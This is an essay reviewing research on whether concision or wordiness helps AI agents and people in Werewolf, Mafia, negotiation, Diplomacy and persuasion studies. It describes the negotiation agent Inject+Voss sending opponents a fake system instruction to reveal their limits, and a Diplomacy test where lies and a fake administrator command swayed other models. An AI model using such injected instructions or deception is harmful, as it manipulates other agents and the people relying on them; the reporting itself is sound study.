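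A player can also say less by speaking less often. *Werewolf Arena* was an early attempt to let LLM agents choose when to speak. Before each turn, every agent bid from 0 (it would rather listen) to 4 (someone had addressed it directly and it had to respond). The highest bidder spoke next, and ties tended to go to players the last speaker had mentioned. Early in a debate, most agents bid 0.

The bids show reverse causation. Players bid the maximum about 40% of the time when the previous speaker had mentioned them. After a Seer exposed a wolf called Ginger in one game, Ginger and a fellow wolf, Jackson, both bid 4, while the other players bid 0 or 2. Someone counting words afterwards would find that the wolves had spoken the most, but they did so because Ginger had already been exposed.

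Bailis and colleagues also matched GPT-4 against Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of the time. GPT-4 wrote longer messages and, when playing the wolves, spoke 3.13 times per round to Gemini's 1.75. Gemini did better overall, especially as the villagers, who sometimes found GPT-4's wordy, indirect style suspicious.

The match is weak evidence that talkative liars lose. It had only ten games and, more seriously, one model played all the wolves and the other all the villagers. Bailis and colleagues report that both models seemed good at recognising the other team by its style. If every wolf writes long messages and every villager writes short ones, a long message identifies a wolf. The match therefore shows the danger of sounding different from the group, which could also be a problem for a terse wolf among talkative villagers.

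Human groups seem to vote against talkative players. Jonnalagadda and Jones analysed 163 human games, mostly One Night Werewolf, and found that players who spoke more often received more votes. These games have a single discussion and no eliminations, so nobody can build up a higher count just by surviving longer. In 19 Werewolf games between LLM agents, the researchers found little or no relation between speaking often and receiving votes.

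We can't yet conclude that LLM voters don't mind talkative players, because a moderate effect could easily go undetected in nineteen games, and the LLM agents played a version with several days, night kills and bidding for turns. The human games don't show whether talking more makes players suspected or being suspected makes them talk more. The same is true of the study by Eckhaus and colleagues, in which human players also tended to vote out the most talkative member of the group. Neither human result shows whether people say less when they lie, because both counts include innocent players, who are the majority.

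Long messages do not necessarily put a player at a disadvantage. The wordy agent that Eckhaus and colleagues placed among human players performed about as well as the humans. To match human timing, it waited about a second per word before posting, and the gaps between its messages were close to the human pattern, though a little more regular. When asked afterwards, 59.6% of the human players correctly identified the AI. They rated its timing at 3.19 out of 5, above its relevance (2.99) and its similarity to a human (2.63). With only 21 games, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate disadvantage from the agent's longer messages.

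### When a player speaks

Speaking order also affects suspicion. Some of Huang and Xiao's groups spoke one at a time, starting from a random seat each day, instead of all at once. These groups voted out the first speaker 1.66 times as often as expected by chance, and that player was usually a citizen. Later speakers mentioned the first speaker in 49% of their statements.

Mafia who spoke later could also copy the safe thing to say. On the first day of the first games, 2% of mafia claimed to be citizens if nobody before them had done so, but 39% did after hearing three such claims. This copying removed the clue that had helped voters when everyone wrote at the same time. Groups that took turns did worse than groups that wrote simultaneously in seven of the nine comparisons, under the same word limit.

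In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu found a small effect in the opposite direction. Three players in the game receive the same word and the impostor receives a related one. The players describe their words, then vote on who has the odd one. Across 90,720 games with nine models, speaking in the middle or late instead of first lowered the impostor's chance of winning by 1.11 percentage points (95% interval 0.55 to 1.64). Fu reports no effect of message length.

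An impostor who speaks early in Fu's game may benefit because the other players have given fewer descriptions that could clash with the impostor's own. In Huang and Xiao's games, the first speaker mainly gives later speakers someone to talk about. The effect of speaking order in Fu's game is tiny compared with the range of impostor win rates, from 27.8% to 69.0%. It could still distort a study of message length if early speakers write shorter messages because they have less to respond to. Replaying a game and changing only the wording of one message, as Li and colleagues did in Werewolf, keeps the speaking order fixed.

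### Wordy liars who blend in

LLM players write much more than people, so they should be much easier to catch if every extra word gave a liar away. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 games of Mafia between GPT-4o agents with 28 games between humans. The agents averaged 110 words per message and 269 messages per game, against 6 words and 73 messages for the humans. Multiplying these averages gives about 29,500 words per LLM game and 430 per human game.

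The researchers removed the players' roles from the transcripts and asked GPT-4 Turbo to name the two mafia in each game. It had nearly seventy times as much text in the LLM games but did slightly worse.

| | LLM games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one of the two mafia | 52% | 59% |
| Same, by random guessing | 38% | 40% |
| Named both mafia | 8% | 13% |
| Same, by random guessing | 2% | 3% |

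Kao and colleagues conclude that LLMs deceive better than humans. The difference is small for so few games, and the averages count the same game several times, because GPT-4 Turbo guessed who the mafia were after reading up to each day of play. The result also reversed on the fourth day, when GPT-4 Turbo named at least one mafia member in 78% of the LLM games and 62.5% of the human ones, but only nine LLM games and eight human games lasted that long.

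Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more words mean more exposure. A likely explanation is that all the GPT-4o agents were wordy, so a long message didn't single out the mafia. Much of the text may also have been impossible to check, because the game has no rooms or tasks and a player can fill 110 words with opinions about other people's behaviour without giving an alibi. And unlike an LLM detector, a group of players can ask questions and force a vague speaker to commit.

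### Games in which silence costs less

Outside social deduction games, a silent player may have little to explain. In lechmazur's *Multi-Agent Step Race Benchmark*, three players talk in public and then secretly choose to move 1, 3 or 5 steps. Players who choose the same number stay where they are, and the first player to reach the finish line wins. Each player wants the others to believe its promises about the next move, but nobody has a hidden role.

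The benchmark includes seven simple programs that never speak. One of them, Silent Greedy, chooses 5 every time. It ranks 26th of 75 entries, ahead of 43 of the 68 language models, and wins 42% of its games, when equally good players would each win a third. Anyone can see the pattern, so its success doesn't depend on concealment. It may do well because opponents who want to avoid a collision have to choose a smaller number.

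Silence alone isn't the advantage, because Silent Random, which chooses its moves at random, comes last and wins 14%. The top entry, GPT-5, takes part in the conversation and wins 64%. The ratings have a wide margin of error, so Silent Greedy's exact rank means little, but the gap between it and Silent Random is large. Since neither program writes any words, that gap comes entirely from how they move.

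The step race also charts each model's average words per message, but the averages are misleading for at least two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ produced such long reasoning that lechmazur passed their output through DeepSeek-V3 to keep only the final, concise text, so their averages partly reflect DeepSeek's editing.

lechmazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark* puts more weight on persuasion. Eight models talk in public and in private pairs, then vote one player out each round until two are left, and the eliminated players choose the winner. It too charts words per message, but limits on length hold down the differences between models. A public statement can have up to 80 words, and the three private messages that follow can have up to 70, 50 and 30.

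Players in this game sometimes treat length as a clue. In one game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet remarked that another player's message was notably longer and more elaborate than the rest, and might come from someone "trying too hard to please everyone". Claude was guessing at a motive, and one remark isn't enough to show that longer messages lose players votes.

A model can also look competent on one leaderboard but not on the other. GPT-4.5 Preview ranks first of 24 models in the elimination game. In the step race it ranks 66th of 75 and wins 23% of its games, fewer than it would if all players were equally good. Some of the models that outrank it in the step race are newer, but Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B also outrank it, and it beats both in the elimination game. If GPT-4.5 has a characteristic message length, that length doesn't go with winning in both games.

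## What words gain or lose in a negotiation

A negotiator, like an impostor, has something to hide, usually the worst terms they would accept. But a negotiator cannot succeed just by escaping notice, because the other side has to agree to a deal.

Suppose a seller could get $60 for a used chair from a dealer, and a buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their gains add up to $60. At a price of $80, for example, the seller gains $20 and the buyer gains $40. This total is the value the deal creates, and each side's share is the value it claims. If they fail to agree, they create no value.

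When a deal covers several issues, the parties can also change how much value there is to divide. Suppose moving in a week early is worth $500 to a tenant and costs the landlord $100. Agreeing on the earlier date creates $400 of value for the two to share, but the landlord may never offer it unless the tenant brings it up. If the tenant explains exactly how much the date matters, the landlord may ask for $450 and so take $350 of that gain.

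### A chair for $80

In February 2025, researchers at MIT ran a competition between AI negotiators. In one negotiation, the agent Mr. Nice Guy offered a used chair to the agent The Arctic Diplomat 2.0. Mr. Nice Guy asked for $100 and gave three reasons, including unexpected expenses. The buyer replied that a similar chair cost $120 at a local store. This made $100 look like a bargain, yet Mr. Nice Guy dropped the price to $90. The buyer offered $80, Mr. Nice Guy suggested $85, the buyer repeated $80, and Mr. Nice Guy accepted.

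The buyer revealed its alternative, which would have hurt it if the seller had used the information. The seller mentioned its expenses to justify its price, but this suggested that it needed the money. Mr. Nice Guy also thanked the buyer in every message, which may have built goodwill but did not get it a better price.

A human seller who heard $80 for the second time might have said nothing and waited. Silence may push the other side to improve its offer, and a negotiator who talks to fill it may give something away. The agents in the competition took turns, so they could hold to their offers but couldn't wait each other out.

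The buyer would have been safer stating only a price. Mr. Nice Guy's main mistake was ignoring what the buyer had told it, and shorter messages would not have fixed that.

### Few words and few rounds

A negotiator can trade ten one-line offers or settle after two long letters, so the number of rounds and the length of the messages are separate measures of concision.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models bargain over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for 30 per unit and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and can write a message with each offer. If they haven't agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing. Assuming demand follows a bell curve, the best contract creates a profit of about 2,160 when demand is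 high and 960 when it is low. A buyer who admits that demand is high therefore tells the seller there is more profit to ask for.

In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself 240 times. The table groups the models into three capability tiers of three models each. The value realised is a percentage of the largest profit the two sides could have made together.

| Tier | Rounds | Value realised | Value realised after a charge for delay | Accepted contracts that lost one side money |
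|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

Perfectly rational negotiators would have needed 1.25 rounds on average. The flagship models took the most rounds but realised the most value, and never accepted a contract that lost either side money. Liang and Xu suggest that capable models search for a good contract by making and rejecting proposals, while weaker ones settle for a rough first offer.

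Taking many rounds does not in itself show skill. GPT-4o-mini, a baseline-tier model, took 3.40 rounds, more than the flagship average, but realised 84.6% of the value, the least of any model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also in the baseline tier, realised 98.7% in 2.45 rounds. The flagship Qwen3-Max realised the same share but took 3.75 rounds, the most of any model.

Extra rounds are worth taking only if they gain more than the delay costs. Liang and Xu told the agents how patient each side was. At a patience of 0.9, a side's profit shrinks by 10% with each further round, so a deal in the third round keeps 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of its value. At a patience of 0.4, it keeps only 16%. When profits are reduced for delay in this way, the flagship models lose their advantage. Qwen3-Max realises 50.8% of the value, compared with 79.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liang and Xu treat the reduction as a stress test, because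 AI agents can finish a round in seconds. Delay could cost a firm more if a manager had to review each offer.

More capable models did not always claim more value. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, which Liang and Xu describe, Claude agents traded employees' belongings, and the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. Liang and Xu found a similar advantage when GPT-5.2 bargained with the weaker GPT-5-mini. Swapping the buyer and seller roles moved the division of value by about 17 percentage points. The pattern did not hold between companies. When selling to other companies' flagship models, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the value, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%.

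The patience that the prompt gave each side affected the division far more than capability did. A study of whether terse agents claim more would therefore need to compare agents with equal patience and account for which company made the model.

### Bargaining with numbers alone

Liang and Xu also tested the extreme case of brevity by running another 2,160 negotiations in which the agents could exchange numerical offers but no words. The main patterns stayed the same. Buyers still got the largest share when both sides were Alibaba's Qwen models, and the smallest when both were OpenAI models.

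For some models, however, the division changed considerably. GPT-5-mini buyers' share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, which would move about 200 from the seller to the buyer on a contract worth 2,160. The division also shifted towards buyers for OpenAI's baseline model, but towards sellers for Google's middle and flagship models.

Because each model bargained with itself, one copy's gain was the other's loss. Words helped GPT-5-mini as a seller and hurt it as a buyer, so the result doesn't support a general rule that the model should say less. The result also doesn't show whose words mattered. GPT-5-mini buyers may have done better because they stopped giving things away, or because they no longer had to read the seller's arguments. Silencing one side at a time would separate these explanations.

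Removing the messages might also have given the models less opportunity to reason. That is probably not the main explanation for GPT-5-mini's results, because it is one of the seven models, out of nine, that can reason privately before answering.

The experiment compares negotiation with words to negotiation without them, so it can't show what would happen if agents made the same points more briefly. Research on human bargaining, which Liang and Xu review, suggests that the content of messages matters. In one experiment, clues in free-form text predicted the outcome. In another, volunteering information made it easier for people to find suitable trading partners.

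### Warm agents and long conversations

The MIT competition provides far more evidence about how agents negotiate in words. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh describes how people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Some were over the price of a table or a chair, and others were over rental or employment contracts with several issues. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their average results came mainly from their prompts. The organisers scored the agents on the value they created and claimed, the impression they left on the other side, and how few messages they needed, which gave participants a reason to aim for short negotiations.

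Another model rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (including friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (including assertiveness and firmness). Warm agents generally got better results, but mostly because they reached more deals. The table shows how much an agent's own result changed, on average, with ten extra points of warmth, holding dominance fixed.

| Negotiation | All negotiations | Only those that ended in a deal |
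|---|---|---|
| Table | +$1.20 | −$1.20 |
| Chair | +$0.60 | −$0.20 |
| Employment contract | +22 points | −7 points |
| Rental contract | +45 points | −18 points |

All of these differences except the $0.20 were statistically significant. An agent that failed to reach a deal got nothing in the furniture negotiations and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the contract negotiations, so avoiding an impasse more than made up for the slightly worse terms that warm agents accepted. In the contract negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth had no clear relation to the total value the two sides created. Warm agents seem to have created value by keeping the other side negotiating rather than by finding better trades.

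The worse terms may partly reflect which deals each agent accepted. An agent that rejects every poor offer will get good terms in the deals it makes, even if it bargains no better than the others.

Dominance had a clearer benefit once there was a deal. In the chair negotiation, agents that scored ten points higher on dominance got about $0.80 more. Too much dominance could prevent a deal. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, whose prompt told it to use ruthless tactics and that only winning mattered. Other agents often walked away, so it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0, which was told to build rapport but also to get as much value as it could, did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, said that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that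 it has to put up with bad treatment.

These effects were small. Warmth and dominance together explained about 1% or less of the variance in what agents got from individual negotiations. People also chose their own prompts, so a warm prompt may have been better in other ways.

The competition measured length in words per message and exchanges per conversation, and the two related differently to success. Warm agents wrote slightly longer messages, with ten points of warmth adding about half a word to a message of roughly 35 words. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and ten points of dominance added about 0.4 exchanges. Long conversations were much more likely to end in an impasse.

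Neither pattern is good evidence that length affects the result. A difference of half a word per message is too small to explain why warm agents reached more deals, and it may exist only because they thanked people more often. Disagreement may also cause long conversations, because agents keep talking after a refusal and stop once they have a deal. Talks about the table averaged 7.4 exchanges and succeeded 75% of the time, while talks about the rental contract averaged 19.9 and succeeded 63% of the time. Pooling the two would make long conversations look harmful even if length had no effect, because the rental contract was harder to settle.

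Stronger models may be able to negotiate in fewer words, though the evidence is slight. When the organisers compared the costs of running two models, GPT-4o used 26% fewer output tokens than GPT-4o-mini in a chair negotiation and 44% fewer in a rental negotiation. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4o also got better terms, or whether it wrote shorter messages or just fewer of them.

Two of the most successful agents gained their advantage from text outside ordinary bargaining. According to MIT Sloan, the overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by analysing its role, ranking the issues and deciding when it would walk away. This preparation took many more words than the offers, but an agent can keep it private. The agent that scored the most points in the contract negotiations had instructions to hide its reasoning from the other side.

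Inject+Voss, one of the best agents at claiming value, tricked its opponents into revealing their limits. It sent them what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, and promised that it wouldn't see the answer. When an opponent later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" This seven-word question was effective because the agent already knew what its opponent would accept, but an observer who saw only the question might credit its brevity. The trick also made a poor impression on opponents, a measure on which Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12%.

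All the competitors used GPT-4o-mini, the least efficient of the nine models that Liang and Xu tested. More capable agents might notice such a trick or make better use of a remark like the one about the $120 chair, in which case careless words would hurt the speaker's result more.

### Talk in Diplomacy

Chair sellers and buyers deal with one person at a time, but players of the board game Diplomacy manage several relationships at once. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Each turn, they exchange private messages and then submit their orders simultaneously. Players can break their promises, so the messages are what game theorists call cheap talk, but a player usually needs allies to make progress.

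Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied 4,000 games of Diplomacy between people. They used a language model to label every message for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, giving reasons and apologising. They then compared each player's tactics with how many supply centres the player gained or lost each year.

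All eight tactics correlated positively with gaining centres, from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. The number of sentences a player wrote also correlated strongly with every tactic, since someone who writes more has more chances to use each one. Some of these correlations may therefore show only that players who wrote more did better, so they don't justify advising players to use all eight.

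Li and colleagues ran a regression that held the number of sentences and tokens fixed. Discussing moves and building rapport still had positive coefficients (0.54 and 0.51), but the coefficients for reassuring the other player (−0.25), passing on information about third parties (−0.15) and sharing personal thoughts (−0.05) turned negative. The regression also let each tactic's effect vary with the amount of text, so these numbers may not be average effects. Still, the sign changes suggest that a player with a fixed number of words would do better to use them for plans and rapport than for reassurance.

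Message length was a weak predictor of whether a player would gain centres. The researchers trained a classifier to predict this from the player's messages, and it was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common result. Discussion of moves accounted for 18.7% of the classifier's predictive power and the number of tokens for 3.7%. These percentages measure how much the classifier relied on each feature, not whether more of that feature helped or hurt.

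Li and colleagues compared the eventual winner of each game with a randomly chosen loser at times when both held the same number of supply centres. Winners used negotiation tactics more often, so they do not appear to have been the quieter players. The difference was clearest in the middle of the game, when both players held five or six centres. It was then about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, a small to moderate gap.

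Comparing players with equal numbers of centres rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, in which players talk more because they already control more of the map. But two players with five centres each can have very different prospects. One may have three willing allies and plenty to arrange with them, while the other is surrounded by enemies and has nobody to write to. The first player would then talk more and win more often, even if the talk had little effect.

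Experiments that add or remove communication avoid much of this problem. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022) compared two groups of otherwise similar Diplomacy agents, one that could negotiate and one that could not. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often under one set of rules for making proposals, and up to 1.56 times as often under another. They exchanged formal proposals rather than persuasive prose, so much of the benefit of communication in Diplomacy may come from coordinating moves, which doesn't require many words.

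Negotiation can also reduce a stronger language model's advantage. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had each tested model play 20 games as France against six copies of a smaller model. Without messages, OpenAI's o3 scored an average of 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, where a point is worth one supply centre to a player that survives to the end without winning. With messages, o3's lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily have been chance. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with the other players made it reluctant to take their territory. The messages may instead have helped Kimi-K2 more. With so few games, the gap may also have narrowed partly by chance.

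Duffy and colleagues also tested which kinds of messages work. They set up a game in which every other player considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve its relations using one method. They ran 20 trials of each method with each of three models as Turkey. Lies and sincere apologies succeeded much more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, which had little success. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded about as often as the best ordinary method and changed the other players' attitudes more than twice as much.

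All the players Turkey had to persuade were copies of Mistral-Small, so other models may respond differently. The experiment also didn't vary the length of the messages. But an agent that wrote long, well-reasoned appeals to Mistral-Small would probably have lost to one that wrote a short lie, and shortening the appeals would not have made them work.

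## How length affects human listeners

In the Diplomacy experiment by Duffy and colleagues, Turkey's reasoned appeals had to persuade copies of one small language model. People might have responded differently, because they sometimes treat a message's length as evidence of its quality. Psychologists have found that a longer message can seem to have more reasons behind it, but that irrelevant or weak additions can make a good case less convincing. Which effect is stronger depends on how carefully the listener thinks and on what the extra words contain.

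### When more arguments seem stronger

In 1984, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had students read three or nine arguments for requiring final-year students to pass an additional exam. The arguments were either all strong or all weak. Some students believed the exam might soon apply to them, while others believed it would come too late to affect them. Students who didn't expect to be affected agreed more after reading nine arguments than three, even when the arguments were weak. For those who thought they might have to take the exam, the quality of the arguments mattered more than the number.

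Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, explain the first result by a rule of thumb. People who don't want to work through a message may assume that a long one is well supported. They are also unlikely to notice weak arguments, since that takes careful reading. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar split with magazine advertisements. Argument quality had more influence on students who were involved with the product, and the endorser's fame had more on those who were not.

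This suggests that a wordy speaker does best with an audience that has little reason to pay attention. Werewolf players have a reason, but a player who has to read seven long speeches before voting may still rely on rules of thumb.

Petty and Cacioppo compared nine arguments with three, so the longer message added content, not padding. Even the uninvolved students may have been responding to the number of reasons rather than the number of words.

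### When extra material weakens a case

Irrelevant information can make people less confident in a conclusion that the relevant information supports. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported this dilution effect in 1981. According to Peters and Rothbart's *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, when people predicted someone's behaviour from a group the person belonged to, details with no bearing on the behaviour weakened their predictions.

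Suppose a voter in Among Us hears that Red was standing beside the body, and then that Red joined the game late and likes the fuel task. Neither of the later details makes Red less likely to be the killer, but a voter who is prone to dilution will feel less sure of Red's guilt. Padding would therefore hurt an accuser with good evidence and help the accused. Red's eighty-word answer might have helped Red in this way, even though Red admitted in it to the walk through Electrical.

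The dilution effect may be weaker between opponents. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to the rules of everyday conversation, which lead listeners to assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant. A listener who suspects the speaker of lying has less reason to make this cooperative assumption, which Grice described. Thinking harder may not reduce the effect, however, because a conscientious listener may try to find a use for every detail.

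Peters and Rothbart instead argue that an irrelevant detail matters because it changes how well a person seems to fit a group. If someone predicts that an engineering student will be good at maths, hearing that the student writes poetry may weaken the prediction, while hearing about the student's digital watch may strengthen it. Their two experiments suggest that dilution can disappear or even reverse when the added details are typical of the group, so extra words do not always weaken a listener's prediction.

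Advertising research has found that adding favourable claims stops helping beyond a certain number. Marginal Revolution's *Make three claims when trying to persuade* (2014) quotes the summary of a paper by Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson, who found that three claims made the best impression when people knew the source wanted to persuade them. A fourth claim made them sceptical of all the claims. Priceonomics describes one experiment in which students read about a cereal with up to six advantages, such as being crunchier and sweeter. The description came either from the cereal box or from an objective source like a consumer magazine.

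The finding is fragile, so it only weakly supports terseness for negotiators and impostors, whose listeners also know that they want something. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) reproduced the peak at three claims only among consumers who weren't picturing the product. The cereal claims were also bare assertions that any manufacturer could easily add. A fourth adjective is a weaker reason to believe something than a fourth piece of evidence, and the students in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment were reading whole arguments.

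### Talking time and leadership

People also judge speakers by how much they talk. The babble hypothesis holds that the amount a person speaks determines whether a group sees them as its leader, regardless of the quality of what they say. LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025) gives the example of people who take charge of meetings without being the most experienced or knowledgeable there.

*Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues, 2020) found that speaking time predicted who emerged as leader even after accounting for intelligence, personality and gender. According to the paper, some earlier experiments had restricted how participants could communicate or what reliable information they could get, while more realistic studies had not always controlled for participants' traits. The researchers also used a two-stage statistical method, which Silicon Canals describes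 as an attempt to separate speaking time from the traits and assigned roles that might cause it.

MacLaren and colleagues do not list quality of contribution among their controls, and controlling for intelligence does not replace it. Two equally intelligent people may differ in how much they know about the task, and the one who knows more will usually have more to say. In PsyPost's *New study finds people who speak more are more likely to be viewed as leaders* (2021), MacLaren said that speaking time might matter only because it goes along with more important behaviour, and that researchers may not yet have found a good way to measure the content of speech. The result therefore shows that talkative people become leaders for reasons other than intelligence, but not that the group would have followed them if they had talked nonsense.

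Speaking time may also partly reflect status that the group has already granted. As Silicon Canals points out, a group can give someone more time to talk by asking them questions or waiting for their answer.

A 2025 study led by Andrew Loignon, *Signaling with babble?*, examined 38 teams that completed a simulated expedition up Mount Everest. On average, members who spoke more seemed more like leaders to their teammates. The study also suggests that listeners interpret the same amount of speaking time differently for men and women.

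Marianne Schmid Mast's 2002 meta-analysis found that people who talked more tended to be more dominant and to seem more dominant to observers. However, dominance is different from competence, and pooling correlations across studies does not adjust them for the speakers' intelligence or the quality of their contributions. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) cites this research as the inspiration for an experiment in which LLM listeners made more mistakes when an argument for a wrong answer was longer.

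These findings are about what observers believe, and they come mostly from groups whose members shared a goal. In the social deduction games that Jonnalagadda and Jones analysed, human players who spoke more often received more votes against them. Talking a lot attracts attention in both settings, but teammates may see it as a sign of leadership, while opponents may find it suspicious. An agent that seems confident and capable in a planning meeting could seem guilty in a game of Werewolf while talking just as much.

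### Replies that changed minds on Reddit

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, explain why they hold it, and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds, so researchers can compare the length of a reply with whether it persuaded the poster.

In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) matched each successful challenger with an unsuccessful one who had replied to the same post in similar words. Picking the challenger with the longer opening reply identified the successful one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the total number of words each challenger wrote in the exchange raised the accuracy to 66%.

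The second figure is harder to interpret because success can lead challengers to write more. A poster who finds an argument promising is more likely to answer it, which gives the challenger a reason to reply. Challengers who exchanged a few messages with the poster did better than those who wrote only once, but after five rounds they had almost no chance of a delta.

Content may explain much of the advantage of longer openings. Successful challengers included more links and used more words that did not appear in the original post, which suggests that they were bringing in new material. A model based on the overlap in vocabulary between each reply and the post picked the winning opening 65.1% of the time. It did almost as well when Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. They caution that none of their findings establishes a cause.

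Later studies also found that successful arguments tend to be longer. In *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023), successful arguments averaged 441 words and unsuccessful ones 305. Lengths varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 432 and 297 words, so many successful arguments must have been shorter than the average unsuccessful one.

Longer comments might succeed more often only because good debaters write more. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) partly addressed this by analysing 963,253 comments with a model that gave each author and each original poster their own baseline. A comment one standard deviation longer than average still had about 43% to 52% higher odds of winning a delta. Only about 1.1% of comments on the forum won one, so this would raise a typical comment's chance to between 1.6% and 1.7%. Storytelling had an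 effect of similar size, and the estimated effect of length shrank when the researchers added detailed measures of how a comment engaged its reader.

Tan and colleagues left out opening replies of fewer than 50 words, mainly to exclude clarifying questions, but this also excluded any argument that succeeded in a sentence or two. Nabhani and colleagues set no minimum, and half of all comments in their source data had 59 words or fewer. Many of those were probably jokes, thanks or questions rather than attempts to persuade. Including them would make short arguments look less effective than they are.

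The forum's users are also unusual because they have agreed in advance that they may be wrong. Moderators remove low-effort replies. *Change My View?* (2026) adds that users choose to take part in good-faith debate, and that polarising political topics are under-represented. These users want to see a full argument, so their preferences are a poor guide to how a hostile voter or a rival negotiator would react to one. A delta may also mark only a small concession.

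### Longer briefs in federal appeals

Judges in the US federal courts of appeals often complain that lawyers' written arguments, called briefs, are too long. In *"Too Many Notes"?* (2015), Gregory Sisk and Michael Heise studied civil appeals in the Ninth Circuit and found that longer briefs were associated with more success for appellants, the parties asking the court to overturn a decision.

Judges are paid to read carefully, so they are probably not following the rule of thumb that Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved students used. Sisk and Heise suggest that complicated cases may explain why appellants with longer briefs win more often. A complicated case gives the lower court more chances to make a mistake and the appellant's lawyer more to write about. The appellant would then be more likely to win and to file a longer brief, even if the judges would have preferred a shorter one.

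The expense of appealing also affects which cases produce briefs at all. A client with a promising case may pay for a better lawyer and more hours of research, both of which could lengthen the brief. The court's rules at the time also capped a main brief at 14,000 words, so the study can't show what happens to lawyers who write far more. Its result is good evidence that long briefs don't usually lose, but it gives a lawyer no reason to expect that adding ten pages to a weak appeal would help.

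### Facts and words in AI persuasion

Researchers can avoid these selection problems by randomly assigning listeners to messages, and AI persuaders let them do this on a large scale. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models discuss political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Each model received one of eight instructions on how to persuade, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or providing facts and evidence.

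The instruction to provide information worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that produced more fact-checkable claims also tended to persuade more (*r* = 0.76), and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. The correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only eight strategies (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99).

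The researchers call the number of such claims in a conversation its information density. The name is misleading for a study of concision, because a conversation can score highly by being long. Separating the effect of more facts from the effect of more words requires a comparison that also accounts for length.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters researched the issues in advance and could earn large bonuses. They averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply. The AI averaged 294 words, replied in under a second, and moved opinions by 4.6 points more.

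The researchers then limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about as long as they did before replying. Its advantage over the same debaters, who had since received about eight hours of coaching, fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The shorter messages contained about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Listeners' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how far they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much.

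This is strong evidence that a persuasive model can lose influence when it has to write less. But the limit also removed claims and slowed the conversation down, so the result doesn't show that the missing words mattered in themselves. When Hackenburg and colleagues entered words and claims into the same statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words.

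Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, came closer to testing concision. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had GPT-4 argue against it. In one version, they told the model to keep its responses as short as possible while remaining persuasive. The model cut its words by 52% but its factual claims by only 32%. It mostly dropped attempts to build rapport and kept its evidence.

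The table compares these experiments. For the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, words per conversation is the average message length multiplied by the average number of replies. The debaters' claim counts are calculated from the reported effect of coaching, which added about 1.6 claims, or 54%.

| Persuader | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Claims per 100 words | Change in belief or opinion |
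|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on conspiracies, usual length | 1,226 | 26.2 | 2.1 | 10.9 points |
| GPT-4 on conspiracies, concise | 588 | 17.7 | 3.0 | 13.8 points |
| AI on UK policy, usual length | about 1,900 | about 37 | 1.9 | about 14 points |
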